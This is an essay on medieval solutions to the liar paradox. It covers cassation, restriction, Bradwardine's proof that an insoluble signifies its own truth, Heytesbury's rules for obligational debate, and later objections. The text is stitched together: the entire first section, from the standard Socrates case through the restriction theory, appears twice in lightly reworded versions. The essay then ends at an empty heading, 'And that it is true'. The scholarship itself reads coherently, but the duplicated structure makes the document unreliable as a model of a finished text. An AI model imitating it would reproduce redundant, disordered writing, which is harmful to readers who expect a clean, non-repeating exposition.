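# Insolubilia: medieval solutions to the liar paradox

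## The paradoxes and the first solutions, about 1130 to 1330

Insolubilia, or "insolubles", is the medieval name for the liar paradox and its relatives. In the simplest one, a man says only "What I am saying is false". Logicians wrote treatises on such puzzles from about 1200 to the end of the Middle Ages, and did their most original work at Oxford and Paris between about 1320 and 1360. The name is misleading because, as the English Franciscan William of Ockham explained, an insoluble is hard but not impossible to solve. Later in the fourteenth century, Richard Lavenham compared it to the bond of love, which people call insoluble although lovers do untie it, with difficulty.

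Much of what modern readers know about this literature comes from Paul Vincent Spade, who catalogued the surviving treatises in 1975, and Stephen Read, who has edited and translated several of them. Together they wrote *Insolubles*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field.

### The standard case

Oxford authors of the fourteenth century usually put the paradox in the third person. Socrates says "Socrates says a falsehood" and nothing else. (The name has little to do with the philosopher. According to Read's *The Calculators on the Insolubles*, it was the usual name for a difficult person.) Is what he says true or false?

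*If true, then false:*

1. Suppose that what Socrates says is true.
2. Then things are as he says, and Socrates says a falsehood.
3. He says only one thing, so that one thing is the falsehood.
4. What he says is therefore false. Nothing is both true and false, so the supposition in step 1 fails, and what he says is false.

*If false, then true:*

5. What Socrates says is false, by step 4.
6. Socrates does say it, so Socrates says a falsehood.
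7. But "Socrates says a falsehood" is exactly what he said, so what he says is true.

Steps 1 to 4 alone prove that Socrates speaks falsely, which is not a contradiction. The contradiction arises in steps 5 to 7. Read observes in *Theories of Paradox from Thomas Bradwardine to Paul of Venice* that most medieval logicians accepted the first part of the argument and tried to block the second. They could challenge the assumption that Socrates has said something at all, that the word "falsehood" can refer to the very sentence it stands in, or that the sentence means only what its words ordinarily mean.

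For these authors, a proposition was a particular sentence that someone spoke, wrote or thought. It is true or false only while it exists, so their examples often suppose that God has annihilated all other propositions. Two utterances of the same words are two propositions, and some authors held that one could be true and the other false. The terms in a proposition *supposit* for things, which roughly means that they refer to them, and what a term supposits for depends on its context. "Animal" signifies every animal, but in "A rational animal is a man" it supposits only for men. As a rule, an affirmative proposition with a term that supposits for nothing is false, and a negative one is true.

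Whether a proposition is paradoxical depends on the scenario (*casus*), the circumstances the logician asks us to assume. "Socrates says a falsehood" is not paradoxical when Plato says it, and it is true if Socrates has said some other falsehood. In a favourite scenario, a landowner lets travellers cross his bridge if they state their business truly and hangs them if they lie. Socrates says that his business is to hang on the gallows. Cervantes later used the story in *Don Quixote*.

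Scenarios belonged to a form of debate called an obligation. An opponent described the circumstances and put forward a starting proposition, usually one false in those circumstances, and the respondent had to accept it unless it was impossible. The opponent then proposed further propositions one by one. The respondent had to grant whatever followed from what he had already conceded and deny whatever conflicted with it. He granted, denied or doubted anything else according to what he knew of the scenario. If he contradicted himself, he had answered badly.

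An insoluble is a trap for such a respondent, which partly explains why medieval logicians treated the subject calmly. Spade and Read find no sense of crisis in them. They mostly wanted to know what to answer when somebody produced one of these sentences in debate, whereas modern logic developed close to the foundations of mathematics, where a contradiction threatened everything built on those foundations.

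### Where the paradox came from

The Greek philosopher Eubulides discussed the liar paradox in the fourth century BCE, and the Stoic Chrysippus wrote many books about it, almost all of which are lost. None of this work seems to have reached the medieval Latin logicians. Cicero had stated the paradox fairly clearly in Latin and called such puzzles *inexplicabilia*, but no medieval author on insolubles uses his word or cites his passage.

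The silence about Epimenides is more surprising. Tradition identifies him as the Cretan whom St Paul quotes as saying that Cretans are always liars (Titus 1:12). Medieval commentators asked why an apostle should quote a pagan, but none is known to have noticed a logical problem. The remark yields only the first half of the paradox, because if it is false, some Cretan sometimes tells the truth, which is no contradiction. However, St Paul adds in the next verse that the testimony is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Insolubles* points out that this gave readers ample opportunity to notice the problem.

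The earliest medieval statement of the liar paradox may be by Adam of Balsham, who taught logic in Paris. In his *Art of Discussing* of 1132, he lists examples of yes-or-no questions, including whether a man who says only that he is lying is telling the truth. He offers no solution and gives no sign of seeing a paradox. The passage may also be later than 1132, because Alexander Neckham revised the treatise half a century later, and its modern editor warned that Neckham may have inserted it.

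Neckham certainly understood the problem. In *On the Natures of Things*, written between 1200 and 1204, he derives both legs of the paradox. If Socrates says only that he lies, and says something true, then it is true that he lies, so he says something false. If he says something false, then it is false that he says something false. So he does not say something false, and since he must say one or the other, he says something true. (This second leg uses a denial and is a little longer than steps 5 to 7 above.) Neckham did not try to solve the puzzle. He presented it as one of the "vanities" of logic, so others were probably already working on it. An anonymous logic book from the second half of the twelfth century does refer its readers to a separate treatise on insolubles, now lost.

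These writers had Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*, which began to circulate in Latin around the time of Adam's book. In chapter 25, Aristotle discusses a man who swears that he will break his oath, and then does. He says the man is an oath-breaker without qualification, though the man has kept his word with respect to that particular oath. The mistake is to take what holds in a certain respect (*secundum quid*) as holding without qualification (*simpliciter*), like concluding that a man is white because his teeth are. Aristotle adds that the case of a man "lying and speaking the truth at the same time" is similar. Because of that remark, generations of logicians classed the liar paradox under this fallacy.

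Aristotle's example fits the liar poorly, because on the usual reading the man swears two oaths and keeps one by breaking the other, while Socrates utters only one proposition. The example would give a real liar paradox only if the same oath were both kept and broken. Some logicians followed Aristotle and called insolubles false without qualification and true in a certain respect. Others said they were neither true nor false without qualification. Richard Kilvington, writing at Oxford in the mid-1320s, drew a comparison with a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship. One should not say without qualification that the captain wants to do this, or that he does not.

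Thomas Bradwardine argued against people who called the liar true in one sense and false in another. He pointed out that the paradox returns with "This proposition is not true in sense φ", where φ is the sense in which they call the liar true. If this proposition is true in that sense, then it is not; if it is not, then it surely is, since that is what it signifies. Philosophers now call a paradox built from the terms of a solution a *revenge* paradox.

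### Cassation

Another early answer to the paradox is that Socrates has said nothing. This view is called cassation, from *cassare*, to annul. The oldest surviving treatise that tries to solve insolubles, the anonymous *Insolubilia Monacensia* of about 1200, defends it and recommends that the respondent tell Socrates "You say nothing". According to *Insolubles* (Bartocci and Read 2024), the reason is that anything Socrates did say would be true or false, and therefore both.

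The answer relies on a distinction between a mental act of asserting and a vocal act of uttering, both of which are required for saying something. On this view the liar performs both acts and still does not "say" anything, and modern scholars admit that they do not see how. The theologian Stephen Langton, at about the same date, gives an easier case: "Socrates, of whom nobody is speaking, is a man". The speaker makes no assertion about Socrates either way, because if somebody is speaking of Socrates, the subject of the sentence refers to no one, and if nobody is, nobody has asserted anything about him.

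Later authors dismissed this view. Walter Burley, writing at Oxford around 1300, objected that cassationists deny the evidence of their senses, since anyone can hear Socrates speaking. Bradwardine pointed to the letters, syllables and words that Socrates produces, and declared "the view of the nullifiers is sufficiently nullified". But nobody had denied that Socrates makes a noise. The question was whether the noise amounts to a statement, which hearing it does not settle. By then hardly any cassationists were left to reply. Only two treatises in favour of cassation survive from the thirteenth century, and support for it seems to have died out after about 1225.

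### Restriction

A restricter grants that Socrates says something but denies that he can be talking about his own utterance. In its general form, the theory is that a term can never supposit for a proposition of which it is part. "Falsehood", as Socrates uses it, must then stand for something else he says. Since he says nothing else, his proposition is an affirmative with an empty term, and it is false. The second leg of the argument fails at step 6. We can call his utterance a falsehood, and he does say it, but "Socrates says a falsehood" does not follow, because "falsehood" in that sentence does not stand for that utterance. One group of restricters instead took "I am lying" to mean "What I said a moment ago was a lie", which is false if I said nothing a moment ago.

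A general ban on self-reference would exclude many harmless sentences. "This sentence has five words" is about itself and is obviously true. Burley gave another example. If the first thing Socrates ever says is "Something is said by Socrates", he is right, and only that sentence makes him right.

Burley therefore kept the ban for the bad cases only, and Ockham also held a limited version. Burley's test is to put the whole proposition in place of the term. If the result is something turned back on itself together with a word such as "false" or "not true", the term cannot supposit for the whole. He justified the rule by arguing that everyone who says anything asserts that it is true, so a man who calls his own statement false implicitly contradicts himself. Not all insolubles are false on this account. If a man's first words are "I am not speaking the truth", then "truth" stands for nothing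 and the proposition is negative, so Burley declares it true.

A paradox can also arise when two propositions refer to each other and neither refers to itself. Let *a* be "*b* is true" and *b* be "*a* is false". If *a* is true, then *b* is true, so *a* is false. If *a* is false, then *b* is not true, so *a* is not false. Some restricters therefore prohibited every circle of reference. But a proposition outside the circle can be paradoxical too. If *b* is "*b* is false" and *a* is "*b* is true", then *a* is outside the circle but affirms the truth of its own contradictory. So some added that a term cannot stand for the contradictory of the proposition it belongs to.

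Each extension makes it harder to say what the forbidden cases have in common apart from being paradoxical. Spade and Read object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a limited ban may amount to saying that all reference is allowed except the paradoxical kind, which is true but uninformative. I think Burley's test partly avoids this objection, because a logician can apply it before deriving any contradiction. But the test as Burley states it does not cover the two-proposition loop.

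## The paradoxes and the first solutions, about 1130 to 1330

Medieval logicians called the liar paradox and its relatives insolubilia, or "insolubles". In the simplest one, a man says only "What I am saying is false". Logicians wrote treatises on these puzzles from about 1200 to the end of the Middle Ages, and did their most original work at Oxford and Paris between about 1320 and 1360. William of Ockham, the English Franciscan, explained that an insoluble is hard, but not impossible, to solve. Later in the fourteenth century, Richard Lavenham compared it to the bond of love, which people call insoluble although lovers do untie it, with difficulty.

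Much of what modern readers know about this literature comes from Paul Vincent Spade, who catalogued the surviving treatises in 1975, and Stephen Read, who has edited and translated several of them. Together they wrote *Insolubles*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field.

### The standard case

Fourteenth-century Oxford writers usually put the paradox in the third person. Socrates says "Socrates says a falsehood" and nothing else. (The name has little to do with the philosopher. According to Read's *The Calculators on the Insolubles*, it was the usual name for a difficult person.) Is what he says true or false?

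*If true, then false:*

1. Suppose that what Socrates says is true.
2. Then things are as he says, and Socrates says a falsehood.
3. He says only one thing, so that one thing is the falsehood.
4. What he says is therefore false. Nothing is both true and false, so the supposition in step 1 fails, and what he says is false.

*If false, then true:*

5. What Socrates says is false, by step 4.
6. Socrates does say it, so Socrates says a falsehood.
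7. But "Socrates says a falsehood" is exactly what he said, so what he says is true.

Steps 1 to 4 prove that Socrates speaks falsely, which is not a contradiction in itself. The contradiction comes from steps 5 to 7. Read observes in *Theories of Paradox from Thomas Bradwardine to Paul of Venice* that most medieval logicians accepted the first four steps and looked for a way to block the rest. They could reject any of several assumptions behind the argument: that Socrates has said something at all, that the word "falsehood" can refer to the sentence it stands in, and that the sentence means only what its words ordinarily mean.

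For these authors, a proposition is a particular sentence, whether spoken, written or thought. It is true or false only while it exists, which is why their examples often suppose that God annihilates all other propositions. Two utterances of the same words are two propositions, and some authors held that one could be true and the other false. The terms in a proposition *supposit* for things (roughly, they refer to them), and what a term supposits for depends on its context. "Animal" signifies every animal, but in "A rational animal is a man" it supposits only for men. As a rule, an affirmative proposition with a term that supposits for nothing is false, and a negative one is true.

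Whether a proposition is paradoxical depends on the scenario (*casus*), the circumstances the logician asks us to assume. "Socrates says a falsehood" is true if Socrates has told some other lie. In a favourite scenario, a landowner lets travellers cross his bridge if they state their business truthfully and hangs them if they lie. Socrates arrives and says his business is to hang on the gallows. Cervantes later used the story in *Don Quixote*.

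Scenarios belonged to a form of debate called an obligation. An opponent described a scenario and put forward a starting proposition, usually one that was false in that scenario. The respondent had to accept the proposition unless it was impossible. The opponent then put forward further propositions one by one, and the respondent had to grant any that followed from what he had already conceded and deny any that conflicted with it. He granted, denied or doubted the rest according to what he knew of the scenario. A respondent who contradicted himself had answered badly.

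An insoluble is a trap for such a respondent, which partly explains why medieval logicians treated the subject calmly. Spade and Read find no sense of crisis among them. They mostly wanted to know what to answer when somebody produced one of these sentences in debate, whereas modern logic developed close to the foundations of mathematics, where a contradiction threatened everything else.

### Where the paradox came from

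Eubulides discussed the liar paradox in the fourth century BCE, and the Stoic Chrysippus wrote many books about it, almost all of them lost. None of this Greek work seems to have reached the medieval Latin logicians. Cicero stated the paradox fairly clearly in Latin, but he called such puzzles *inexplicabilia*, and no medieval author on insolubles uses his word or cites his passage.

The silence about Epimenides is more surprising. St Paul quotes the remark that Cretans are always liars (Titus 1:12), and tradition identifies the speaker as Epimenides, himself a Cretan. Medieval commentators asked why an apostle should quote a pagan, but so far as anyone knows, none of them noticed a logical problem. Strictly, the remark yields only half of the paradox. If it is true, it must be false, because a Cretan said it, but if it is false, then some Cretan sometimes tells the truth, which is no contradiction.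 Yet St Paul adds in the next verse that the testimony is true, so readers had ample opportunity to notice the difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Insolubles* point out.

The earliest medieval statement of the liar paradox may be by Adam of Balsham, who taught logic in Paris. In his *Art of Discussing* of 1132, he lists, among examples of yes-or-no questions, whether a man who says only that he is lying says something true. He offers no solution and gives no sign of seeing a paradox. The date of the passage is doubtful because Alexander Neckham revised the treatise half a century later, and its modern editor warned that Neckham may have inserted the passage.

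Neckham certainly understood the problem. In *On the Natures of Things*, written between 1200 and 1204, he derives both halves of the contradiction. Suppose Socrates says only that he lies. If he says something true, then it is true that he lies, so he says something false. If he says something false, then it is false that he says something false. So he does not say something false, and since he must say one or the other, he says something true. (This second half uses a denial and is a little longer than steps 5 to 7 above.) Neckham presented the puzzle as one of the "vanities" of logic and did not try to solve it. Others were probably already working on it, because an anonymous logic book from the second half of the twelfth century refers readers to a separate treatise on insolubles, now lost.

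These people did have Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*, which began to circulate in Latin around the time of Adam's book. In chapter 25, Aristotle discusses a man who swears that he will break his oath, and then does. Aristotle says the man is an oath-breaker without qualification, though he has kept his word with respect to that particular oath. The mistake is to take what holds in a certain respect (*secundum quid*) as holding without qualification (*simpliciter*), as if a man with white teeth were therefore white. Aristotle adds that the case of a man "lying and speaking the truth at the same time" is similar, and generations of logicians classed the liar under this fallacy because of that remark.

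The example fits the liar paradox poorly because, on the usual reading, the man swears two oaths and keeps one by breaking the other, whereas Socrates utters one proposition. The example would be a real liar paradox only if the man kept and broke the same oath. Some logicians followed Aristotle and called insolubles false without qualification and true in a certain respect. Others said they were neither true nor false without qualification. Richard Kilvington, writing at Oxford in the mid-1320s, compared them to the case of a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship. In his view, we should not say without qualification either that the captain wants to do this or that he does not.

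The Oxford master Thomas Bradwardine argued against people who called the liar true in one sense and false in another. If φ is the sense in which they call it true, the proposition "This proposition is not true in sense φ" creates a new paradox. If it is true in sense φ, then it is not true in that sense. If it is not true in sense φ, then it surely is, since it signifies that it is not. Philosophers now call a paradox built from the terms of a proposed solution a *revenge* paradox.

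### Cassation

Another early answer, known as cassation (from *cassare*, to annul), is that Socrates has said nothing. The anonymous *Insolubilia Monacensia* of about 1200, the oldest surviving treatise that tries to solve insolubles, defends this view. Its author recommends that the respondent tell Socrates "You say nothing". As *Insolubles* (Bartocci and Read, 2024) explains, the reason is that anything Socrates did say would be true or false, and therefore both.

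The answer depends on a distinction between a mental act of asserting and a vocal act of uttering, both of which are required for saying something. On this view the liar performs both acts and still does not "say" anything, and modern scholars admit that they do not see how. The theologian Stephen Langton, at about the same date, gives the easier case of "Socrates, of whom nobody is speaking, is a man". If somebody is speaking of Socrates, the subject of the sentence refers to no one, and if nobody is, nobody has asserted anything about him. Either way, the speaker has asserted nothing about Socrates.

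Later authors rejected this view. Walter Burley, writing around 1300, objected that cassationists deny the evidence of their senses, since anyone can hear Socrates speaking. Bradwardine pointed to the letters, syllables and words that Socrates produces, and declared that "the view of the nullifiers is sufficiently nullified". But these objections show only that Socrates makes a noise, which nobody had denied. The dispute was over whether the noise amounts to a statement. Only two treatises in favour of cassation survive from the early period, and support for it seems to have died out after about 1225, decades before Burley wrote.

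### Restriction

A restricter grants that Socrates says something but denies that he can be talking about his own utterance. The general theory is that a term can never supposit for a proposition of which it is part. When Socrates says "falsehood", the word must then stand for something else he says. He says nothing else, so his proposition is an affirmative with an empty term and is therefore false. The second leg fails at step 6. We may point to his utterance and call it a falsehood, and he does say it, but "Socrates says a falsehood" does not follow, because "falsehood" in that sentence does not stand for his utterance. One group of restricters instead took "I am lying" to mean "What I said a moment ago was a lie", which is false if I said nothing a moment ago.

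A general ban on self-reference would rule out many harmless sentences. "This sentence has five words" is about itself and is obviously true. In Burley's example, Socrates speaks for the first time and says "Something is said by Socrates", which is true only because he is saying it.

Burley therefore applied the ban only to the bad cases, and Ockham also held a limited version. To test a case, Burley puts the whole proposition in place of the term. If the result refers back to itself and includes a word such as "false" or "not true", the term cannot supposit for the whole. He justified the rule by arguing that everyone who says anything asserts that it is true, so a man who calls his own statement false implicitly contradicts himself. Not all insolubles are false on this account. If a man's first words are "I am not speaking the truth", "truth" stands for nothing and the proposition is negative,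 so Burley declares it true.

Paradoxes can also arise when no proposition refers to itself, as when *a* is "*b* is true" and *b* is "*a* is false". If *a* is true, then *b* is true, and so *a* is false. If *a* is false, then *b* is not true, and so *a* is not false. Some restricters therefore banned every circle of reference. But if *b* is "*b* is false" and *a* is "*b* is true", then *a* is outside the circle, yet it affirms the truth of its own contradictory and is also paradoxical. Some therefore added that a term cannot stand for the contradictory of the proposition it belongs to.

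With each extension it becomes harder to say what the forbidden cases have in common apart from being paradoxical. Spade and Read argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a limited ban may amount to permitting all reference except the paradoxical kind, which is unobjectionable but uninformative. Burley's test partly avoids this objection, because a logician can apply it before deriving any contradiction. But as Burley words it, the test does not cover the loop of two propositions.

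### Bradwardine's attack and Segrave's reply

Nobody in the Middle Ages seems to have raised the charge of emptiness, but Bradwardine raised a related objection, that the contradiction depends on many assumptions and his opponents had no good reason to blame self-reference in particular. In his *Insolubles*, from the early 1320s, he spent two and a half chapters arguing against restriction before he presented his own theory, on which an insoluble signifies its own truth as well as its own falsehood. The best reason he could think of for his opponents' view was that, without a ban on self-reference, the same proposition would be true and false, and insolubles would have no solution. Since he had a solution without any ban, he dismissed this reason as a concoction of people "who do not know how to respond otherwise".

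Restriction had been the leading theory, but after this it had few defenders. The ablest was Walter Segrave of Merton College, Oxford, who answered Bradwardine around 1330 in the treatise that Bartocci and Read edited in 2024. Segrave tried to supply the missing reason for the restriction. From Aristotle's remark that the "is" in a statement also signifies that the statement is true, he concludes that every proposition signifies its own truth unless it contains a contradiction. The subject and predicate take their supposition from the verb that joins them, so neither can supposit for anything that would make the whole proposition signify its own falsehood. The restriction covers the proposition itself, its equivalents, its contradictory and whatever implies it.

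Segrave also changed the name of the fallacy, to Aristotle's fallacy of accident. In its stock example, the Hidden Man, you know Coriscus, and Coriscus is the man approaching, yet you do not know the man approaching because he is wearing a mask. According to Read's *Walter Segrave's 'Insolubles'*, Giles of Rome had traced the error to a term that changes its supposition during the argument, and Burley had refined this account. Segrave finds the same shift in the liar argument "This is a falsehood, and Socrates says this, so Socrates says a falsehood". The word "falsehood" supposits for Socrates' utterance in the premise but cannot do so in the conclusion. He therefore concludes that in the standard case Socrates does *not* say a falsehood, although what he says is one. Paul of Venice, who attacked the theory at the end of the century, reported the opposite verdict, but Bartocci and Read find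 the "not" in both manuscripts of the passage.

Segrave denied that Aristotle's passage on the oath-breaker was about insolubles. A man who swears "I am forsworn" swears a truth, but swears it badly, because its truth depends on his act of swearing. He is forsworn, and no contradiction follows.

This meets Bradwardine's demand for a reason, but Segrave needs Bradwardine's own principle, that a proposition signifies whatever follows from it, to get from Aristotle's "is" to the truth of the whole proposition. And if a proposition does signify its own truth, one could just as well conclude that the liar contradicts itself and is false, without restricting its reference. Segrave's second argument concerns "A falsehood exists", where there is no other falsehood. Either "falsehood" supposits for this proposition or it does not. If it does, the proposition is true, and "falsehood", which supposits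 only for falsehoods, does not supposit for it. So in either case it does not. The editors reply that the contradiction shows only that some assumption is wrong, and that choosing to reject this one is arbitrary without an independent explanation.

### Dumbleton and the regress

Cassation had one more defender, John Dumbleton, also of Merton College, who revived it in the 1340s in his *Summa* of logic and natural philosophy. He started from the view that a spoken or written term signifies nothing by nature, but only while it calls something to the mind of a person who understands it, and that an utterance is a proposition only if it communicates.

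To understand "This is false", said of itself, a hearer must grasp what "this" refers to, which is "This is false". He must therefore understand "'This is false' is false", where the inner "this" has to be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. Since he never fully comprehends the utterance, Dumbleton holds that it is not a proposition and that a respondent should refuse any scenario that supposes it is. Gilbert Ryle made much the same point in 1951. Burley's objection does not defeat this view, because Dumbleton accepts that the sound is made and even that it signifies in some way.

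The standard case is treated differently. According to an anonymous Oxford summary of Dumbleton's treatise, which Read discusses, the respondent may accept the scenario and should attack the reasoning. "Falsehood", unlike "this", is a general word and can stand for other propositions. It cannot stand for the proposition it belongs to, because that would start the regress, so Socrates' sentence means that he says some other falsehood. He says no other falsehood, so the sentence is false. Step 7 fails because the falsehood he utters is not one his sentence is about. Dumbleton thus combines cassation with restriction, and his reason for restriction does not depend on paradox. It also applies to harmless sentences. "A truth exists" leads to no contradiction in a world with no other proposition, but Dumbleton has to reject that scenario too.

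## Bradwardine, Heytesbury and the idea that the liar says more than it seems to, 1320s to 1370s

Unlike the cassationists and restricters, Bradwardine accepted that Socrates utters a proposition and that it can refer to itself. But he rejected the assumption that "Socrates says a falsehood" signifies only that Socrates says a falsehood. In his view, Socrates' proposition also signifies that it is itself true. It therefore contradicts itself and is simply false.

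Burley had already said that everyone who says anything asserts that it is true. Bradwardine tried to prove this for propositions that signify their own falsehood, rather than assume it about all propositions.

### Definitions and postulates

Bradwardine defines a true proposition as one that signifies *only* as is the case, and a false proposition as one that signifies otherwise than is the case. Because of the "only", everything a proposition signifies must hold for it to be true, and a single failure makes it false. For example, "Some man is running" signifies that a man is running, but also that there is a man and that there is a runner.

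An old joke argument helps explain the definitions. Whoever says that you are an ass says that you are an animal. Whoever says that you are an animal says something true. So whoever says that you are an ass says something true. Read (2015) explains in *Truth, Signification and Paradox* that Burley accepted the first premise, provided that "says" concerns things and not the exact words, but rejected the second. Being an ass includes being an animal, so a man who calls you an ass also says that you are an animal, but he says it as part of something false. Bradwardine, writing a year or two later, relied on both halves of this answer. He held that we say whatever follows from what we say, and that we speak truly only if all of it holds.

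He listed six postulates. One of them allows a term to supposit for the proposition it belongs to, which restricters had denied. His main proof uses four others:

- *Bivalence:* every proposition is true or false, and none is both.
- *Closure* (his second postulate, under a modern name): a proposition signifies whatever follows from what it signifies.
- *De Morgan's law:* if "p and q" is not the case, then either p is not the case or q is not the case.
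- *Disjunctive syllogism:* from "p or q" and "not q", p follows.

This is the closure postulate as Bradwardine uses it. His wording differs slightly, and modern scholars disagree about how to read it, but it clearly includes what follows given how things are now as well as what follows unconditionally.

### The proof

Let *s* be a proposition that signifies that *s* is false. Bradwardine's second thesis is that *s* is false and also signifies that *s* is true. There are two cases.

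*Case 1: s signifies that s is false, and nothing else.*

1. Suppose that *s* is false.
2. Then something that *s* signifies is not the case (definition of falsehood).
3. The only thing *s* signifies is that *s* is false, so *s* is not false (assumption of this case).
4. So *s* is true (bivalence).
5. "*s* is true" therefore follows from "*s* is false". Since *s* signifies that *s* is false, it also signifies that *s* is true (closure).

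So *s* signifies something else, and case 1 is impossible. This does not yet prove that *s* signifies its own truth, because step 5 depends on the assumption just refuted.

*Case 2: s signifies that s is false, and also φ.* Here φ is everything else that *s* signifies, joined into one long conjunction.

1. Suppose that *s* is false.
2. Then "*s* is false and φ" is not the case (definition of falsehood).
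3. So either *s* is not false or φ is not the case (De Morgan's law).
4. So either *s* is true or φ is not the case (bivalence).
5. This follows from "*s* is false", which *s* signifies. So *s* signifies that either *s* is true or φ is not the case (closure).
6. But *s* also signifies φ, and from φ and the disjunction in step 5 it follows that *s* is true (disjunctive syllogism).
7. So *s* signifies that *s* is true (closure).

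Only case 2 is possible, so *s* signifies both that it is false and that it is true. No proposition is both (bivalence), so something that *s* signifies is not the case. Therefore *s* is false (definition of falsehood).

Bradwardine begins with a proposition that signifies that it is *not true*, then uses bivalence to extend the result to one that signifies that it is *false*. His thesis therefore covers "This proposition is not true" as well.

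### The standard case and revenge

The words of Socrates' proposition, *A*, do not mention *A*, but Socrates says nothing else, so if he says a falsehood, *A* is false. By closure, *A* therefore signifies that *A* is false. By the second thesis, it also signifies that *A* is true. These cannot both hold, so *A* is false.

Steps 1 to 4 of the original paradox are therefore sound. Bradwardine also accepts steps 5 and 6, which conclude that Socrates says a falsehood because he says *A* and *A* is false. He rejects step 7, which infers that *A* is true because this is what Socrates said. That Socrates says a falsehood is only part of what *A* signifies, and *A* is true only if everything it signifies is the case. Bradwardine could thus agree with Aristotle that the liar speaks truly in a certain respect (as regards part of what *A* signifies) and falsely without qualification.

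But Bradwardine has now said "Socrates says a falsehood" himself, so he has to explain how he can speak truly when Socrates, using the same words, speaks falsely. He answers that they utter two different propositions. Socrates' proposition, *A*, is about itself, while Bradwardine's, *B*, is about *A*. Since *B* does not signify that *B* is false, the second thesis does not apply to it. *B* signifies that *A* is false, as it is.

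Bradwardine then imagines an opponent who uses the closure postulate against him. The proof seemed to derive *A*'s truth from *A*'s falsehood. If that derivation is valid, then *B*, which signifies that *A* is false, must also signify that *A* is true. *B* would then be as contradictory as *A*. Bradwardine replies that *A*'s truth does not follow from its falsehood alone. In case 1 it did follow from falsehood alone, but only on an assumption that turned out to be impossible. In case 2 it follows from *A*'s falsehood together with φ, and *B* does not signify φ.

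In *Paradoxes of Signification*, Read defends this reply but notes an unresolved problem. Bradwardine says he deduced his result with the help of "certain truths". But φ is everything else that *A* signifies, including that *A* is true, which is not a truth.

Denials raise a similar problem. If *A* is false, then "*A* is not false" is false too, so two contradictory propositions seem to be false together. Bradwardine answers that they are not contradictories. To contradict *A*, one must deny everything it signifies, by saying "It is not the case that *A* is both false and true". This denial is true, as the contradictory of a falsehood should be.

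### "You do not know this proposition"

Medieval collections of insolubles also included paradoxes about knowledge. Suppose that you know the proposition "You do not know this proposition". Then it is true, so you do not know it, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore you do not know it. But this is what the proposition signifies, and you have just proved it, so it seems that you do know it.

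Bradwardine further holds that if a proposition signifies that a certain person does not know it, it also signifies that this person does not know that he does not know it. This second part is false here, because you have just proved that you do not know the proposition, and so you know that you do not. The proposition is therefore false, and nobody can know a falsehood. You do know another proposition in similar words, which refers to this one and not to itself.

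The solution has the same form as before, but its proof is weaker. In *Thomas Bradwardine and Epistemic Paradox*, Read (2018) holds that Bradwardine's argument is flawed and that a different one is needed to show that the proposition is false.

### Dumbleton's objection

Ralph Strode, writing around 1359, called Bradwardine the first person to discover anything of value about insolubles. But few logicians accepted his whole theory, and Read thinks closure was the reason. Dumbleton objected that, under closure, every proposition would signify that the first cause, God, exists. These logicians held that God's existence is necessary, and by a common medieval rule a necessary truth follows from anything. So "A man is running" would signify, among other things, that God exists.

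This does not undermine Bradwardine's verdicts about truth. Whatever follows from what a true proposition signifies is also the case, so closure cannot make a true proposition false. But signification now has little to do with what a speaker means or a hearer understands, which for Dumbleton was the whole purpose of signification.

One could avoid Dumbleton's example by adopting a stricter notion of what follows. Read's *Consequence, Signification and Insolubles in Fourteenth-Century Logic* describes a tradition, associated especially with English logicians, in which the premises of a formally valid argument must already signify everything that the conclusion signifies. "A man is running" contains nothing about God, so God's existence would not formally follow from it. But the stricter notion would not suit Bradwardine, because he needs "*A* is false" to follow from "Socrates says a falsehood",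 which does not contain it. It follows only because Socrates happens to say nothing but *A*.

### Heytesbury's rules

William Heytesbury, another fellow of Merton College, kept the idea of an additional signification but gave up closure, and Bradwardine's proof along with it. In the first chapter of his *Rules for Solving Sophisms* (1335), he treats insolubles strictly as moves in an obligation.

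Spoken and written words signify by convention. "Socrates says a falsehood" could, if people so agreed, signify that two and two make four, and then it would cause no trouble. Heytesbury therefore defines an insoluble scenario by means of a condition. It is a scenario that mentions some proposition such that, *if* the proposition signifies there only as its words commonly suggest, then it is false if true and true if false. What the respondent should do depends on what the opponent stipulates:

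- If the opponent says that the proposition signifies *only* as its words commonly suggest, the respondent must reject the scenario, because it leads to a contradiction.
- If the opponent says that the proposition signifies as its words commonly suggest, but leaves out "only", the respondent should accept the scenario. He should grant the insoluble whenever the opponent proposes it, and deny that it is true.

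Steps 1 to 4 of the paradox show that Socrates' proposition is false, so the respondent must grant "Socrates says a falsehood" and deny that it is true. These answers sound odd together, but they are consistent as long as Socrates' proposition also signifies something that is not the case. John Hunter, who later adopted a version of the theory, added that if the opponent says nothing about how the words signify, the respondent can only doubt the proposition.

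The opponent will ask what else the proposition signifies. Heytesbury replies that the respondent does not have to answer. The scenario implies that the proposition signifies something more but does not specify what, and the respondent's job is only to grant, deny or doubt what the opponent puts forward.

At the end of the century, Paul of Venice argued that this refusal was fatal. For all the respondent knows, the words might signify that God exists. The proposition would then be necessarily true, so the respondent has no right to deny that it is true. Heytesbury has a good answer, although Read does not report one. The scenario requires the words to signify at least what they commonly suggest. If the only other thing they signified was that God exists, everything they signified would be the case and the contradiction would return. The respondent therefore knows that some part of the additional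 signification is not the case.

In the twentieth century, the logician Arthur Prior used similar reasoning to reach a different conclusion. Suppose Epimenides, a Cretan, says that everything Cretans say is false, and everything else Cretans say *is* false. This leads to a contradiction. Prior concluded that some other Cretan must have said something true, which is hard to believe, because one Cretan's remark would then guarantee that another has told the truth. Read explains that on Heytesbury's approach, it follows instead that Epimenides' words signify more than they seem to.

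Heytesbury thought his solution was nearer the truth than any other, but he did not claim that it or any other was "altogether satisfactory, because I do not see that this is possible". He also admitted that some objections might be impossible to answer fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him with most medieval authors, who were confident that a complete solution existed.

Spade later raised an objection that seems to justify this caution. It concerns the proposition "Things are not as the words of this proposition commonly suggest". Supposing that things are as its words commonly suggest leads to a contradiction, so they are not. But that is what the words commonly suggest, so they are. An additional signification does not remove the contradiction, because the proposition is only about what its words commonly suggest.

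Read argues that Bradwardine escapes this paradox because he does not divide a proposition's signification into a primary part and an additional part. Bradwardine's text only partly supports this defence, because it allows that one part may come to mind first. For example, a proposition of the form "Only S is P" first represents to the mind that S is P, and not that nothing else is. We can then form the proposition "Things are not as this proposition first represents to the mind". Read answers that no part of an insoluble's signification comes before the others, but Bradwardine's example makes it hard to see why one could not.

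### "And that it is true"

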